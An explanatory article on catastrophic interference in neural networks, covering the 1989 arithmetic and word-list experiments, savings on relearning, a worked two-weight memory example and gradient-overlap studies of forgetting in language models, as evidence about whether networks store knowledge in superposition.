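# Catastrophic interference as evidence that neural networks store knowledge in superposition

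## What does it mean to store many facts in the same weights?

Catastrophic interference, also called catastrophic forgetting, is the abrupt, severe loss of earlier learning that can occur when an artificial neural network trains on new material. Psychologists described it in 1989 in small networks that learned one set of items and then another. They argued that it happens because a network stores everything it knows in one shared set of weights, with no separate slot for each fact, so changing the weights for one fact also affects the others. Some philosophers concluded that such networks hold no discrete beliefs. Whether forgetting supports these claims depends on what "shared" and "separate" mean, and both words are ambiguous here.

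### Units, weights and training

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit has an activation, a number that lasts only while the network processes one input. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that remains afterwards. To compute its activation, a unit multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection between them, adds up the products, and usually squeezes the total into a fixed range such as 0 to 1. Input units receive the input, output units give the network's answer, and the units in between are called hidden units. A row of hidden units is a hidden layer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, all the units follow much the same rule, so what a network can do must depend mainly on its weights.

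The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them. The trainer presents an example, compares the network's output with the desired one, and changes all the weights slightly in the direction that would bring the two closer. Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating these changes, starts from the error at the output units and works backwards, layer by layer, to find how much each weight contributed. A typical training run repeats this cycle hundreds of thousands of times. The basic procedure does not check how a change affects examples that are not being presented at the time.

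In 1986, the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a neural network to produce the past tenses of English verbs, using the same weights for every verb. The weights that produced "went" from "go" also produced "sent" from "send". The network learned first from a set with many irregular verbs, then from several hundred verbs, most of them regular. As it learned the regular verbs, it also began adding "-ed" to irregular ones, producing forms like "broked" that more training had to correct.

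### A look-up table and a network

A conventional computer memory stores each item at its own address, which a program must have to retrieve the item. Overwriting one item leaves the others unchanged. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts this with a network in which different items are different patterns of activity over the same units. A pattern that is not active does not exist anywhere, but the network can re-create it from a fragment because learning has changed the weights. Each weight helps to store many patterns, so it is "impossible to point to a particular place" that holds any one of them.

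*Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) already distinguishes temporary activations from the small weight changes that remain after an experience, which it calls the experience's trace. Each trace is spread over many weights and each weight takes part in many traces, so the same weights hold many items at once, an arrangement known as superposed storage. McClelland and Rumelhart contrasted this with theories in which memory stores each experience separately and blends them only at recall. Such a memory seemed to need unlimited storage and a way to search it. Their model instead blends experiences as it stores them. The resulting composite behaves as though it had learned the typical member of a category, but it also keeps some peculiarities of individual cases.

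Hinton and colleagues gave a statistical explanation of how the same weights can hold unrelated items. Storing an item changes a very large number of weights, each by a very small amount. These changes all help the network recall that item, so their effects add up, but for an unrelated pattern some help and some hinder, so they mostly cancel.

When patterns are related, the effects of the weight changes do not cancel, which is much of the attraction of storing facts in the same weights. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If its pattern for gorillas resembles its pattern for chimpanzees, the same weight changes will also make it more likely to answer that gorillas like onions. A table with one row per animal would need an extra mechanism to draw that inference. Hinton and colleagues acknowledged that this effect is useful when the network has to generalize, but is called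 interference when the task is to remember a list of unrelated items accurately.

### Van Gelder's definition

By the late 1980s researchers were calling many different things "distributed", and the philosopher Tim van Gelder complained that nobody had given a general definition of the word. In his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), he proposed that the essence of distribution is superposition, or "multiple contents represented over the same space". He reviewed the competing definitions in a 1991 survey, and LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* retraces the argument.

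The most popular competing definition was that a representation is distributed if it uses many units instead of one. Van Gelder objected that this definition is too broad. A mental image, as its defenders conceive it, extends over a whole region of cortex, but nobody in the debate wanted to call it distributed in the sense that neural networks had made interesting. A look-up table would also meet the definition if each entry were written across its own thousand memory cells. Spreading an item out protects it against the loss of any one cell, but doesn't determine whether changing another item will affect it.

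A second candidate is coarse coding, in which each unit responds to a broad range of inputs. These ranges overlap, so several units together can identify an input precisely even though no single unit can. LibreTexts objects that overlapping circles in a Venn diagram locate a point in the same way, and a Venn diagram is not a neural network.

Two items are superposed if the same resources represent both of them. The resources can be units, as when different items are patterns of activity over the same units, or weights, as when there are "multiple different associations encoded in one set of weights". Van Gelder accepted that superposition comes in degrees. Some resources may represent only some of the items, whether items count as superposed can depend on what one counts as a resource, and a given resource can hold only a limited amount. For example, a Hopfield network, a classic model of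 memory in which every unit connects to every other, can reliably store fewer than a fifth as many random patterns as it has units.

LibreTexts objects that van Gelder's definition also fits older symbolic models, which aren't neural networks but describe many concepts with one set of features. If the entries for robin and canary both include "has wings", the two concepts share a resource. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, separates composition from superposition. In a compositional code, one unit stands for green and another for square, and a green square activates both. Each unit keeps its meaning whatever it combines with. In a dense code, four units can stand for sixteen different coloured shapes, one for each combination of on and off, and no unit means anything by itself. Van Gelder's definition covers both codes, while Olah reserves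 "superposition" for the dense kind. Van Gelder came to doubt his own approach, and in an encyclopedia entry, *Distributed vs. local representation*, he allowed that defining distribution by how items map onto resources may be misguided and that its essence might be some other property.

These disputes are about what counts as "distributed". The argument from forgetting requires only a definition of what it means for two items to depend on the same weights, and van Gelder's is good enough for that.

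### Storage in weights and features in activations

Most current work on "superposition" in neural networks is about activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to pass many features through a layer with fewer units than features. A feature is a property of the input, such as a text being in French. The network represents it with a direction, a pattern of activity across the layer that is stronger the more the feature is present. A layer can have only as many fully independent directions as it has units, or dimensions. When each feature was present only rarely, the trained networks represented more features than that by letting their directions overlap.

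The number of almost independent directions in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents this as part of the explanation of how a layer with thousands of dimensions could represent millions of concepts. However, reading one feature also picks up a little of any overlapping feature that is active at the same time. The network can tolerate this interference if few features are active at once.

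The two literatures have a common source in van Gelder, whom Klindt and colleagues cite for the present-day notion in *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), but they now define superposition differently. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), requires that the directions of the features overlap and that a single reading procedure recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Suppose two features each activate the same two units, but in patterns at right angles to each other. Van Gelder would call these features superposed because they use the same units, but Shi and colleagues would not, because the directions do not overlap and each feature can be read without any trace of the other. Their survey also explicitly excludes work on packing several trained models into one set of weights.

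Superposed storage is a property of weights, while superposition of features is a property of activations, and either can occur without the other. A language model begins by looking up each word or word fragment in a table that has one row of weights per entry. The table has far more entries than dimensions, so the rows cannot all be independent directions, and some of the resulting activations must overlap. Each entry still has its own separate weights. In the opposite case, one block of weights links many inputs to many outputs, and the patterns for the inputs do not overlap at all. Every weight then serves every link, but no features are in superposition.

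Evidence about activations therefore does not automatically apply to weights, or the reverse. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) describe activations as representing information, and weights as reading it, transforming it and writing the result. They observe that finding a feature in the activations does not directly reveal which weights create or use it. Finding thousands of overlapping features in a layer does not show how the network stores its facts, and watching a network forget does not measure the overlap between features. The two phenomena are still connected because weights act on whatever activations reach them. When the activations for two items overlap, a weight change meant for one can also affect the other.

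### Three ways to be separate

Two items are *separate by place* if different weights hold them, much as a table holds each item in its own row. An ordinary trained network may partly separate items this way without being designed to. LibreTexts describes a 2005 experiment by Medler, Dawson and Kingstone, who trained a network on a logic problem, worked out what each of its 16 hidden units did, and then removed the units one at a time. The more local a unit's role was, the more severe and specific the damage from removing it. We therefore have to test how far a given network superposes its storage, rather than assume it from the fact that it is a neural network.

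Two items are *separate by direction* if they share weights but their keys, the patterns used to look them up, do not overlap. Similarly, two radio stations fill the same air, but a receiver tuned to one does not pick up the other. *Superposition of many models into one* (Cheung et al., 2019) added the weights of several networks into one set and gave each task its own rotation of the inputs, so that inputs for different tasks arrived along independent directions. With the right rotation, one network could be retrieved from the sum. This requires spare room, which usually exists because natural images and sounds vary in far fewer ways than their number of dimensions would permit. It also requires knowing which rotation to apply. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) explores a case with no such selector, adding up small weight updates trained for different networks and applying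 the whole sum to each network. The hypothesis is that each network responds selectively to its own part of the sum.

Two items are *separate under intervention* if some available change to the network alters one and leaves the other unchanged. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. Many units in several layers might carry that fact, with no weight reserved for it. They argue that one particular combination of weight values would still implement it. Removing that combination should make the network lose the fact without changing its behavior on any input that does not call for it.

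This is still partly a hope. Braun and colleagues recovered such combinations in toy networks whose workings they knew. A successor to their method has since split the weights of a language model with about 67 million parameters into components. But Shi and colleagues report that a determined search still found ways of removing supposedly irrelevant components that drastically changed the model's output. Cao and colleagues report finding editable components in models as large as Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters, though their main comparison examined only one block of weights per model.

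Items stored in separate places are also separate under intervention, because one can always change the weights of one without changing the weights of the other. The converse does not hold, since the fact about the sky would have no weights of its own and could still be removed alone. Separateness under intervention also depends on which changes count as "available". Someone who knows the right combination of weights can make a change that ordinary training might never make. In the classic demonstrations of catastrophic interference, the change is ordinary training, continued on new material. Which of these kinds of separateness is forgetting evidence about?

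## What did the 1989 experiments find?

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described a small network that learned to add one to other numbers, then learned to add two, and lost most of the first skill within a few rounds of practice on the second. Their chapter, *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, gave the phenomenon its name. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff independently found much the same thing in networks that memorized lists. While the chapter was still in press, two researchers at McGill University reran the arithmetic experiment, found the same loss, and argued that it was less significant than it seemed.

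### The ones and the twos

McCloskey and Cohen's network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, with 2,600 weights connecting each unit to every unit in the next layer. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) built an exact copy and explained how it represented arithmetic in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* Twelve input units stood for the first number, twelve for the second, and four for the operation, such as plus or times. Each digit switched on three neighboring units: 0 used the first to third, 1 the second to fourth, and so on. Digits one apart shared two units, digits two apart shared one, and digits further apart shared none. The output used the same code, with twelve units for the tens digit of the answer and twelve for the ones digit.

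This code gives some problems very similar input patterns. For example, "1 + 5" and "2 + 5" each switch on seven input units and share six of them, yet the network has to output 6 for one and 7 for the other. Later explanations of the forgetting rely on this kind of overlap.

McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on the 17 "ones" facts, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. After about 35 epochs, or passes through the whole set, every output unit was within 0.1 of its target, which was 0.9 for units that should be on and 0.1 for the rest. They then trained the network only on the 17 "twos" facts, which include 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 from the first set. They chose this order because they thought it resembled the way children learn arithmetic. After each epoch on the twos, they tested the network on the ones.

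How fast accuracy on the ones fell depends on what counts as a correct answer. McCloskey and Cohen's "best match" criterion counts a response as correct if the network's output is closer to the pattern for the right answer than to the pattern for any other possible answer. By this criterion, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one epoch of training on the twos, and to 30% after two. Other accounts of the experiment count an answer as correct only if every output unit is within 0.5 of its target, and they report 20% accuracy within five epochs, 1% after ten and 0% by the fifteenth.

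Hetherington and Seidenberg used best match in their replication. They trimmed each set to 16 problems so that none appeared in both, and averaged over five runs. The number of ones problems answered correctly fell from 16 to 8.6 after one epoch of training on the twos and to 2.8 after five. They also measured error as the sum of squared differences between target and output across the output units. It rose from 0.038 to 0.734 after the first epoch and to 1.41 after the fifth. By either criterion, about four fifths of the ones problems were lost after five epochs. In McCloskey and Cohen's network, performance dropped sharply at first even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, although the network was still training on them.

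The network was large enough to hold both sets. When McCloskey and Cohen trained it on problems drawn at random from both, it learned the full table of sums and the products too. They called this "concurrent" training, though most later writers call it "interleaved". The order of training determined whether the same network retained all the facts or lost most of the early ones.

### Two lists of words

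People also forget old material when they learn new material, so McCloskey and Cohen needed a human standard. They took it from *"Fate" of First-List Associations in Transfer Theory* (1959), by the psychologists Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood. *Short-Term Reductions in Retroactive Inhibition as a Function of Unreinforced Recall* (Delprato, 1968) describes the method. People learned eight pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", until they got through the list once without a mistake. Then they learned a second list that paired the same syllables with different adjectives. Some stopped after one trial, others after five, ten or twenty. Everyone then had four minutes to write down both adjectives for each syllable.

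Barnes and Underwood asked for both adjectives to test an older theory, which held that the first association keeps its full strength and merely loses out to the second at recall. People who have plenty of time to write down both adjectives don't have to choose between them, so if the first is still missing, the association itself has presumably weakened. Barnes and Underwood found that people recalled fewer and fewer of the first adjectives as they practiced the second list, and psychologists generally took this as the first conclusive evidence of unlearning. But the decline was gradual, and people could still recall more than half of the first list when they had learned about as much of the second as they were going to.

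McCloskey and Cohen gave a network an equivalent task. Part of its input represented the syllable, and another part indicated which list the question was about. Without the second part, the same input would have called for two different outputs. The network learned every pair when it was trained on both lists together, but it lost the first list almost completely when it was trained on one and then the other.

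O'Reilly and McClelland (2000), in *The Importance of Modeling for the Future of Molecular Studies of Learning*, reproduce the human and network curves side by side. The human chart covers 20 trials on the second list and the network's covers 50, but a trial is hardly the same thing for a person as for a network, so it is fairer to compare how much of the second list each had learned by the time the first was gone. The network's score on the first list fell to practically zero before it could answer any item from the second. It also tended to produce something close to the second list's answer when the input specified the first list.

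McCloskey and Cohen tested whether the interference came from their choice of network and training settings. They varied the number of hidden units and the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights. They also trained the network well past the point where it knew the first list, froze some of its weights so that new training could not alter them, and replaced the targets of 0.1 and 0.9 with 0 and 1. None of these changes reduced the interference to anything like the human level.

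McCloskey and Cohen concluded that some interference will occur whenever new learning alters weights that hold old learning, and that more new learning causes more disruption. In networks trained by backpropagation, the disruption was catastrophic when training was sequential, but not when it was interleaved. Researchers who worked on superposed storage would already have expected some interference, but McCloskey and Cohen objected that their colleagues had described it "as if it were mild and/or readily avoided". Their experiments are strong evidence that interference can be severe. They are less direct evidence about storage, because the tests scored the network's answers, and the claim about shared weights is an explanation of those scores.

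### Recognizing what was on the list

*Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) examines a different ability, recognition. In a recognition experiment, people study a list of items one at a time, then see a mixture of old and new items and say which were on the list. Word-pair experiments instead require them to produce an answer to a cue. Ratcliff modeled recognition with "encoder" networks, which learn to reproduce their input at the output. An item counts as familiar if the network reproduces it accurately.

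A single learning trial on new material could significantly damage a network's memory of items it had learned well, and its output for an old item was often a blend of that item and a newer one. In the larger networks, items learned in groups survived better than items learned singly, but the networks still forgot much of them. Adding hidden units did not reduce the forgetting.

Ratcliff's other, less famous finding concerns recognition rather than forgetting. As people study a list more, they get better at telling its items from new ones. In the networks, this discrimination either got worse with learning or improved and then declined. An encoder network can fail in this way if it learns to copy whatever it receives, because it then reproduces new items nearly as well as old ones, and both count as familiar. What it learned about the old items has spread to the new ones, much as training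 a network on chimpanzees also changes its answers about gorillas. The spread is a fault here because the task is to remember which particular items appeared.

Ratcliff tried several repairs, including a network that had already learned other material and one whose input included a pattern for the context, as in McCloskey and Cohen's word lists. None solved both problems. He limited his conclusion to models of human memory and tasks in which the material is not all available at once during learning.

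### Was the forgetting total?

Hetherington and Seidenberg reproduced the collapse but doubted that a wrong answer proved the old learning had gone. In human experiments, as McCloskey and Cohen themselves noted, unlearning is almost never complete. Delprato had shown this with people who learned two lists in succession. Some of them then repeatedly tried to recall the first list without ever seeing the correct answers. On a final written test, they remembered more of it than people who had spent the same time on an irrelevant task. The extra attempts gave no such benefit to a control group that had never learned a second list. Some of the answers that seemed to have been unlearned must therefore still have been in memory.

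Experimenters can test a network for traces of forgotten material with a method that Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced in 1885 for human memory. They teach the material again and check whether the network relearns it faster than it learns equally difficult new material. The difference is called savings. Hetherington and Seidenberg trained the network on the ones for 40 epochs and then on the twos for another 40, after which it answered only 12.5% of the ones correctly. They then trained it on a mixture of the ones and a new set, the threes. If training on the twos had erased the ones, the network should have learned both parts of the mixture at the same rate.

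After three epochs of this retraining, the network answered 86.3% of the ones correctly, and after five epochs 97.5%. These results alone are weak evidence that it had retained anything about the ones, because over the same five epochs it did about equally well on the threes, which were new to it. After 80 epochs of addition, it may just have become quick at learning more addition. The better evidence is that over the first 25 epochs taken together, the network made reliably fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. A fresh network trained on the same mixture from the start showed no significant difference between them, so the ones were not simply easier, and something about them had survived in the first network's weights.

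Hetherington and Seidenberg found a similar rebound in a much larger model, which had learned to pronounce 2,897 one-syllable words from their spelling. They gave it 20 extra trials on "pint", and its pronunciation of "tint" got worse. Two trials on "tint" then brought the error for that word below its level before the "pint" trials.

If a few reminders are enough, the training schedule is the most likely cause of the forgetting. Children do not stop practicing the ones for good when they start on the twos. Hetherington and Seidenberg pointed out that schoolbooks usually order problems by the size of the answer, and that practice sheets mix new problems with familiar ones. McCloskey and Cohen had criticized interleaved training as unrealistic, but strict blocks were unrealistic too. So Hetherington and Seidenberg tried a compromise, with five stages that gradually introduced new sets of problems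 and phased out old ones. Each set had 13 problems, with no overlap between sets. The table shows how many times the network went through each set in every epoch.

| Stage | Ones | Twos | Threes | Fours | Fives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

When training added the twos in stage 2, performance on the ones dipped slightly and soon recovered. Later additions also caused dips, which were noticeably smaller by stage 4. Stage 5 was the most important test because it contained no ones. After 35 epochs of it, or 2,730 trials on other problems, the network still answered an average of 11.8 of the 13 ones (91%) correctly by best match. In the strictly blocked version, five epochs had been enough to ruin performance on the ones.

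It is unclear how much of this was due to the reminders. By the end of stage 4 the network had also practiced four sets of sums, and addition is very regular. A network that has learned some of the pattern depends less on having stored each fact, and new sums that follow the pattern change it less. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (the summary of a 1993 workshop, not McCloskey and Cohen's chapter of the same title) reports that Hetherington later tested a similar idea. He first trained a network on many items of the same type as those it would then learn in sequence, which virtually eliminated the interference.

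Hetherington and Seidenberg showed that the loss in the addition network was not total and that its severity depended heavily on the training schedule. This makes it hard to treat the amount of forgetting as a direct measure of how a network stores knowledge, because the same weights, units and code produced a severe loss under one schedule and a mild one under another. Their savings result also distinguished whether a network can still give an answer from whether its weights still hold any trace of it, which the original experiments had not done. The same distinction matters for language models, which sometimes recover a lost ability after very little retraining.

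Much of the original finding still held, however. Performance on old problems collapsed under strict blocks, and the collapse was essentially the same with 13, 25 or 50 hidden units. The gradual schedule worked by bringing old problems back, so it can't help a network that will never see the old material again. It also doesn't answer Ratcliff, because the items in a recognition experiment do come in strict sequence, are simple and unrelated, and go by too fast for much rehearsal. Hetherington and Seidenberg conceded that backpropagation in multilayer networks could not explain this kind of memory, but doubted that most learning resembles it. They described their own results as a few points in a very large space of possible networks and schedules, and warned against deriving general principles from toy problems, including their own.

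By the 1993 workshop, all the contributors were using savings to measure forgetting. Later work found that some networks had lost more of their old knowledge and did not quickly recover the old answers when retrained. Networks with the same fall in accuracy can therefore retain quite different amounts of knowledge.

Rats can show a similar pattern. When rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, and then after 40 again, the second switch took them as long as the first, with no sign that having learned the 40-second interval before helped them relearn it. Other rats learned both intervals mixed together from the start. After a long period with only the 40-second interval, they could switch quickly to 8 seconds and back.

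## Why does learning something new disturb what was learned before?

A memory with only two weights can reproduce the kind of forgetting that McCloskey and Cohen found in a network with 2,600. It has two input units and one output unit, and its output isn't limited to a fixed range. Its input, called the key, is a pair of numbers, one for each input unit. The memory multiplies each weight by the matching number in the key and adds the two products, which gives the dot product of the weights and the key, w · k. With weights (1, 0), it returns 1 for the key (1, 0).

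### One lesson in a two-weight memory

Suppose we want the same memory to return −1 for a second key, (0.6, 0.8). At present it returns 0.6, so the error e, which is the target minus the answer, is −1.6. Gradient descent, the method behind backpropagation, changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the number in the key that the weight multiplies:

new w = w + η e k

Here η is the learning rate. To find the effect on an old key, k′, take its dot product with the new weights. The answer used to be w · k′ and is now w · k′ + η e (k · k′), so

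change in the old answer = η × e × (k · k′).

The second key has length 1, so a learning rate of 1 removes the whole error in one step. The weights become (1, 0) − 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.04, −1.28), and the memory now returns −1 for the second key. The dot product of the two keys is 0.6, so the answer for the first key changes by −1.6 × 0.6 = −0.96, from 1 to 0.04.

This loss occurs only when the keys overlap and the memory's output for the new key is wrong. If the target for the new key had been 0.6, the output would already have been right, and the overlap would have done no harm. According to the workshop summary *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, the psychologist Robert French reported that forgetting in larger networks is worst when items overlap heavily in the hidden layer and the output for the new item is far from its target.

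Taking smaller steps doesn't reduce the total interference if training continues until the new answer is right. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step lowers the old answer by 0.096 and the tenth by 0.037, because the error shrinks as the memory learns, but the drops still add up to 0.96. This fits two of the 1989 results. Changing the learning rate did little to reduce the interference, and the first epoch of new training did the most damage.

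Extra practice on the old item before the new one is learned doesn't prevent forgetting. Once the network's answer is exactly right, the error is zero, so further training doesn't change the weights. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, complained that a network trained 1,000 times on an association forgets it just as quickly as one trained 100 times.

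### The order of the lessons

The weights (1, −2) give the correct output for both keys, 1 for the first and 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 for the second. The memory learns these weights if training alternates between the two lessons, taking one full step on each.

| Lesson | Weights afterwards | Answer for (1, 0) | Answer for (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| New item | (0.04, −1.28) | 0.04 | −1 |
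| Old item | (1, −1.28) | 1 | −0.42 |
| New item | (0.65, −1.74) | 0.65 | −1 |
| Old item | (1, −1.74) | 1 | −0.79 |
| New item | (0.88, −1.91) | 0.88 | −1 |

After the fifth lesson on the new item, the old answer is 0.98. The severe loss after the first lesson came from stopping there.

The two weights can be pictured as coordinates on a plane, as in *Free-Lunch Learning*. The pairs of weights that give the right answer for the first key form a straight line. Those that are right for the second key form another line, and the two lines cross at (1, −2). *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) explains that gradient descent on one item ends at the point on that item's line nearest to the starting weights. When the second key is learned after the first, that point is usually not on the first key's line, so the answer for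 the first key is no longer right.

The weights are, however, closer to the crossing point (1, −2), where the memory gives both answers. Their distance from it is 2 at the start, 1.2 after the first lesson on the new item and 0.72 after the next lesson on the old one. Each lesson, even the one that nearly wiped out the old answer, multiplies this distance by 0.6, the dot product of the two keys.

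Forgetting also depends on how similar the keys are, but it does not always increase with similarity. Evron and colleagues proved that learning two tasks once each, in sequence, causes no forgetting if the angles between their keys are all 0 or 90 degrees, and that intermediate angles cause the most. Nearly identical keys cause little forgetting in this result because it assumes that some set of weights of limited size fits both tasks, so those keys must have nearly identical targets. In McCloskey and Cohen's addition problems, nearly identical keys could have different targets, so the result does not rule out more interference between similar items there.

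If the new key is moved closer to the old one, to (0.96, 0.28), and its target stays at −1, one full step changes the old answer from 1 to −0.88. The weights (1, −7) still fit both items, but recovering the old answer as well as before now takes about 60 rounds of alternation instead of five.

With many tasks, the order can matter even more. If each task appears only once, Evron and colleagues can construct sequences that make the model forget almost everything. Each task closely resembles the one before, so the weights make little progress toward a joint solution. The last task, however, is nearly at right angles to most of the earlier ones. If the tasks keep repeating, in a fixed cycle or at random, forgetting shrinks toward zero. Their guarantee for random order doesn't get worse as the number of tasks grows, but the worst case for a fixed cycle does.

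### Interference is not lack of room

A memory can also lose items because it is full. Suppose the two-weight memory must also return 0 for a third key, (0, 1). That requires the second weight to be 0, but the first two items require it to be −2. No pair of weights fits all three items, so the memory will get at least one wrong whatever order it learns them in.

French described how Sparse Distributed Memory loses old items when it gets too full. The model has a million storage locations and writes each item to about a thousand of them. New items do little harm to old ones until the memory holds somewhat fewer than 100,000. After that, it loses old items and can't store new ones properly either. A network trained by backpropagation can lose old items much earlier, when it is "nowhere near its theoretical storage capacity", and it still learns the new item well. French trained a network with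 eight hidden units on eleven associations, then on one more. When he tested it on one of the original eleven, at least one output unit was almost always wrong by more than 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Researchers can distinguish the two failures by interleaving the training, as with McCloskey and Cohen's network. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) makes the same argument for modern deep networks. Both failures can occur in language models. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that limited capacity sets a minimum amount of forgetting, but that a model with enough capacity may still forget, depending on how its trainers optimize it.

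### Shared weights without interference

The two-weight memory can learn two keys at right angles without forgetting the first. Starting again from (0, 0), it learns the key (0.6, 0.8) with target 1, which sets the weights to (0.6, 0.8). The second key is (−0.8, 0.6) with target −1. The memory returns 0 for this key, so the error is −1, and the second lesson changes the weights to (1.4, 0.2). The output for the first key is now 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is still exactly 1, and the output for the second is −1.

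The second lesson changed both of the weights that held the first item. The rise in the first weight added 0.48 to the first answer and the fall in the second weight subtracted 0.48, so the changes cancelled. Both items still depend on each weight. For example, setting the first weight to zero would change the answers from 1 and −1 to 0.16 and 0.12. The items are stored in separate directions across the same two weights. This is superposed storage as van Gelder defined it, and there is no interference, so shared weights alone can't cause forgetting.

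Hinton and colleagues expected this cancelling between unrelated patterns, and the dot product shows how much to expect. The cancelling is complete when two patterns are at right angles, and there was none in the first example.

### Keys that the network learns

In a network with a hidden layer, the weights into the output units work much like the two-weight memory, but their keys are the activations of the hidden units, which depend on learned weights. Inputs that look quite different may therefore have similar keys, and similar inputs may have different ones.

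French measured the overlap of two hidden-layer patterns by taking the smaller of the two activations at each unit and averaging over the units. For example, the overlap of (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2) is 0.3. He proposed that interference is directly proportional to this overlap. His measure doesn't include the error, and it differs from the dot product, but when activations are between 0 and 1, both measures are zero for the same pairs of patterns.

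Nonnegative activations also make cancellation harder. Their products cannot be negative, so the dot product of two items' activations is zero only if no hidden unit is active for both. The output weights can then keep the items fully separate only if the items use different hidden units. This restriction did not apply to the two-weight memory because one of its keys contained a negative number. To reduce interference, French trained networks toward patterns with only a few active units.

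Backpropagation tends to learn new patterns by changing the hidden units that old patterns already rely on. Sutton (1986) explained why in *Two Problems With Backpropagation and Other Steepest-Descent Learning Procedures For Networks*, three years before the catastrophic interference experiments. He considered an output unit that receives input from three hidden units, A, B and C, through weights of 0.1, 1 and 10. Other things being equal, a small change to the weights feeding C affects the output ten times as much as the same change for B, and a hundred times as much as for A. Gradient descent makes the largest changes where they have the largest effect, so it mostly alters C and leaves A, which is hardly in use, almost unchanged. C has a large outgoing weight because it was already useful for the old patterns, so altering it disturbs what the network had learned.

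Sutton pointed out that training could instead have reduced C's outgoing weight and left its incoming weights alone. C would still have detected the same feature, and increasing the outgoing weight again could have quickly restored C's influence. Gradient descent is not biased toward such reversible changes.

Learning can also reduce overlap. In Hetherington's pretrained networks, which hardly forgot at all, the hidden-layer patterns for new items were closer to right angles than in untrained networks. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* attributes the improvement to this reduced overlap. The same new item can therefore cause a lot of forgetting in one network and very little in another of the same size.

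### From keys to gradients

New training changes the weights into the hidden layer as well, so we need a measure of overlap that covers every weight. For each weight, ask how much the network's output for an item would change if we nudged that weight slightly. The list of answers is the gradient of the output, with one number per weight. In the two-weight memory, the gradient is simply the key. In any network, a small enough step on a new item changes the output for an old one by approximately

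η × e × (gradient for the new item · gradient for the old item).

*Distal Interference* (2024) uses this dot product to study how training on one input affects outputs for very different inputs. It notes that two gradients can be at right angles even though neither contains a zero. This generalizes the second two-weight example, since both items can depend on every weight in the network without a small step on one affecting the other.

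Within a single layer, this dot product is the product of two overlaps. One is between the two items' activations entering the layer, and the other is between the output's sensitivities, for each item, to the units the layer feeds. Two items with similar activations therefore need not interfere in that layer if the output depends on those units differently for each item.

An old output can also stay the same after large weight changes. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) shows that the output is exactly preserved if the total change to each layer's weights is at right angles to the old item's activations entering that layer. Methods for editing single facts in language models rely on a weight change of similar form. The paper tested the condition on a network that learned the hundred categories of small photographs in CIFAR-100 a few at a time. The more strictly training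 enforced the condition, the smaller the stray activations for old photographs were, and the less the network forgot.

Many researchers instead compare the gradients of the loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) says that two examples interfere if the dot product of their loss gradients is negative. If it is positive, transfer occurs, meaning that learning either example improves performance on the other. Sharing more weights increases the potential for both interference and transfer. What French called overlap therefore also lets a network apply facts about chimpanzees to gorillas.

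This version is convenient, but it can miss forgetting. When an item's answer is exactly right, its squared error is at a minimum, so the gradient of its loss is zero. In the first two-weight example, the dot product of the loss gradients is therefore zero just before the step that takes the old answer from 1 to 0.04. The problem is less serious in language models because they never assign the right word a probability of exactly 1, so some gradient remains.

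### Gradient similarity in language models

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested whether loss gradients predict what language models forget. They gave five Qwen and Llama models four sets of multiple-choice questions and trained each model on the questions it got wrong. For each question the model had got right, they measured the similarity between that question's gradient and the gradient for the training questions. Among the questions with negative similarity, they compared the most negative third with the least negative third.

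In all 20 combinations of model and question set, the models forgot more of the third of questions with the most negative gradient similarity than of the other group, usually by a wide margin. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, a Qwen model with about seven billion weights forgot 36% of the most negative third and 0.9% of the other group. The weakest result was for a Llama model on medical questions, which forgot 12.6% and 11.1%, so gradient similarity explained little of the forgetting there.

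Yang and colleagues also split the dot product into the contributions of individual weights. For the seven-billion-weight Qwen model on MMLU, the positive contributions added up to 710 and the negative ones to −1,242. The positive contributions cancelled more than half of the negative effect, but the rest was enough to make the model forget 193 questions while it learned 127. When they froze every weight with a negative contribution and trained the others, the model learned 189 questions and forgot none. The method needs the old questions to find those weights. Still, its success means that the model had room for the new answers, and that some weight changes would have added them without losing the old ones, although ordinary fine-tuning didn't make those changes.

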